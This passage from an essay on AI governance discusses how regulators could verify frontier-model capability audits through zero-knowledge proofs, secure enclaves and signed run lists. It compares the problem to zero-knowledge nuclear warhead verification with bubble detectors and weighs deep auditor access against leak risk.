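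*Reporting.* The 12 officials and reviewers can check the result without reading the test or the replies. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed attaching a proof to a private model's benchmark results so that users don't have to take them on trust. But a proof of one score doesn't show that there were no others. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that outsiders cannot confirm that an audit transcript is complete. The enclave could number every run and sign the list, which would stop anyone from dropping a bad result, as long as nobody ran the test elsewhere.

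*Tying the result to the deployed model.* The regulator can send harmless questions to the public service and ask for proofs that the answers came from the tested weights. With FlashProve, it would need one proof per request and a commitment, which Pogorelec reports is 6.5 MB. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and a failed match would be a clear sign of that. The check wouldn't show whether the company had changed its filters.

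| Stage | Who sees hazardous material in an ordinary audit | Who sees it with the tools | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | 8 specialists | The same 8 | A commitment and a broad description |
| Fixing the model | Nobody | Nobody | A commitment to each version |
| Eliciting | 4 testers | The same 4 | Methods, budgets and scores |
| Running the test | 6 developer staff | Nobody | A signed report from the chip |
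| Grading | 3 of the 8 specialists | The same 3 | The result, a proof of the arithmetic and the spread of marks |
| Reporting | 12 officials, lawyers and reviewers | Nobody | A verdict and a signed list of runs |
| Tying to the deployed model | Nobody | Nobody | A match or a mismatch |
| Different people in total | 30 | 12 | |

If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak falls from 26% to 11%. That is a large improvement, but the tools replace only people who handle or approve the evidence. The people who have to understand it remain, and they know the most about the subject. An audit of hacking ability could involve fewer readers, because a program can check many attacks by running them.

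### How to inspect a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. Past arms-control treaties mainly counted missiles and bombers, which are hard to hide. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage would require inspectors to tell real ones from dummies, but warhead designs are closely guarded secrets.

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The host country must be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it isn't rigged. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, report that people who have worked on these machines usually expect the host to supply them. The host can then easily make sure nothing leaks, but the inspector has great difficulty ruling out tampering.

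In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested that inspectors should never measure the secret. They published the idea in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method compares each warhead with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through both. Dense or thick parts let fewer neutrons through, so an ordinary neutron image would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons the reference warhead blocks from reaching it.

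Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version with detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles. These contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The host measures its warheads in private and preloads a set of detectors for each item, including the reference.
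2. The inspector chooses an angle and a neutron energy, and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item.
3. They expose the items to the neutrons, while both sides monitor the source.
4. They count the bubbles and check that every detector has the same total, apart from random variation.

Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,200 bubbles. The table shows two detectors behind a genuine warhead and behind a fake with some material missing.

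| Position | Preloaded bubbles | Added through a genuine warhead | Total | Added through the fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a thick part | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,350 |
| Behind a thin part | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 1,200 |

A genuine warhead of any design gives a total of 1,200 bubbles at every position. An inspector could have produced the same readings without a warhead, so they reveal nothing about its design. A digital proof is shown to leak nothing in the same way, because a simulator can imitate it. The fake's total of 1,350 is 150 bubbles too high, which is more than four times the random variation of about 35 (√1,200).

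The random variation in the total must not reveal the design either. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles, the total would vary only by about √500, or 22, and an inspector with enough readings could work out that 500 of the bubbles came from neutrons that had passed through the warhead. The host therefore uses neutrons to create the preload too, so the preload also varies randomly and the total varies by about 35 at every position.

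A cheating host could preload a set of detectors to match a fake, but it wouldn't know which item the inspector would pair with that set. If one of 25 inspected items is fake, the host escapes detection only if the inspector pairs the fake with the one false set out of 26, so the host gets caught 96% of the time. Cheating may also expose part of the design, because mismatched detectors no longer give a flat reading.

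Philippe and colleagues tested this on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes, using seven detectors with about 1,200 bubbles in each. A matching pattern gave the expected flat result. The test clearly detected when the left and right sides were swapped, or when a steel cube was added or removed. Replacing one steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. It caused a deviation that a genuine item would also show about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions.

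Nobody has yet turned this into a settled inspection method. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) says that researchers still haven't fully worked out an optimal protocol, despite decades of research.

### Why the reference has to be genuine

The readings show only that the items match. If the reference and the inspected items were all dummies, the detectors would still all show 1,200, and the inspector would approve them. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest taking the reference from a missile or bomber in active service that the inspector chooses. A country is unlikely to put dummies on weapons it may have to use.

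A hidden test needs a trusted answer key for much the same reason. If the specialists wrote down wrong answers, by mistake or to help the developer, a capable model could get a low score. The proof of that score would still be valid, and the commitment would preserve the errors. An outside specialist could check a random sample of the key, though one more person would then have seen part of the test. If 5% of the answers were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

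The best equivalent of a warhead from an active missile may be a model already known to have the capability. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give CB-1 help, so a CB-1 test that Mythos 5.1 fails is probably a bad test. There may be no such model for CB-2, since Anthropic places even Mythos 5.2 below that threshold. The regulator could instead check whether specialists who didn't write the questions can answer them, but this again means more people see the questions.

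Inspectors can do without a reference by checking agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains a minimum mass of plutonium. But Glaser and colleagues warn that the host then knows exactly which deceptions will go unnoticed. A capability test with a fixed pass mark has a similar weakness, because a developer can aim to score just below it. The warhead method is therefore a better guide to proving that two sets of weights match than to proving what either can do.

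### Is the technology ready?

In *Beyond Training*, dated 10 September, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI systems in use. Ansari classed zkML as "Requires R&D" because important parts were missing and might take roughly 5 to 10 years to develop. Researchers had demonstrated it on small models, but the computing overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. Enclaves were "near-term", or about two to three years away, because the technology existed and companies mainly had to build it into their services. Ansari also examined companies' evaluation tools and found that none of these companies signed their test results cryptographically.

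FlashProve came out less than eight weeks later. It handles a large model, so the claim that demonstrations exist only for small models is out of date. Its overhead is still too high to prove every reply to every customer, and no company offers such proofs as a regular service. But an auditor can wait for a proof and needs only a few thousand of them. zkML now seems to fit Ansari's description of "near-term" for short answers, while "Requires R&D" still seems right for long reasoning and agents.

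Secure hardware can handle long answers today, and Google DeepMind has already used it with outside evaluators. But an enclave is a kind of information barrier, so it has the same weakness that troubled the warhead inspectors. Both sides have to trust a machine that holds the secret, and in Google's pilot the host supplied that machine.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the inspector could supply the barrier instead. The host would keep it afterwards and could take it apart before releasing the result. That works for warheads because only the host has a secret. An enclave also holds the evaluator's questions, which would be at risk if the developer kept the machine while it ran.

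The threat also depends on who runs the machine. Ansari found enclaves at least partly adequate in eight of the nine combinations of attacker and skill level where they applied. But no method in the paper was adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. *AViD Workshop 2026* similarly concludes that attestation from hardware in a hostile state's data centre is unlikely to be enough on its own. A sound proof doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, which is a reason to keep working on zkML even where enclaves need much less computation.

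### Should an overseer get reasons as well as a verdict?

The strongest demand for proofs comes from people considering agreements between rivals. *AViD Workshop 2026* discusses how companies in several countries might slow AI development together, which would require each to show the others that it was keeping its promises. Anthropic also suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of development. Rival governments won't let each other's inspectors read weapon protocols or copy weights. They may not trust the same chip makers either, since only a few companies make suitable hardware. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, 2026) extends the case for proofs to training, but lists 13 open research and engineering problems.

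Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, including to model internals, records of training and computing use, and staff interviews. They argue that audits should cover the whole company, including models that only its employees use. A proof about one committed model can't cover all of this, and it can't show why the model got its result. A model's plan may fail because the model lacks essential knowledge, or because of one scaling error that a specialist would quickly correct. Both plans might get the same score, but the second model is much more dangerous, and a regulator would want to know which kind of failure it was before the next version arrives.

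Even when auditors have deep access, the company may choose what they see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but proofs could help auditors reach them by confirming that the model they studied is the one in use and that nobody altered its scores. Auditors can also limit who sees the most sensitive material, for example by letting only some of the team read it at the company's offices. The regulator could get the full report and the public a redacted one.

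For a regulator overseeing companies in its own country, I expect the benefits of some deep access to outweigh the risks. In the example above, letting two cleared inspectors read everything would raise the number of readers from 12 to 14 and the chance of a leak from 11% to 13%. That seems a reasonable increase in risk in exchange for knowing why the model passed.

 The sum comes out differently between rival governments, because a single inspector from the other side gives that side the material for good.

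Rival governments would also disagree about the answer key, since neither would trust specialists chosen by the other. Each could write its own test and answer key. The other side's model would then have to answer questions its owner cannot see, which would require either an enclave both governments trust or encrypted computation much faster than today's.
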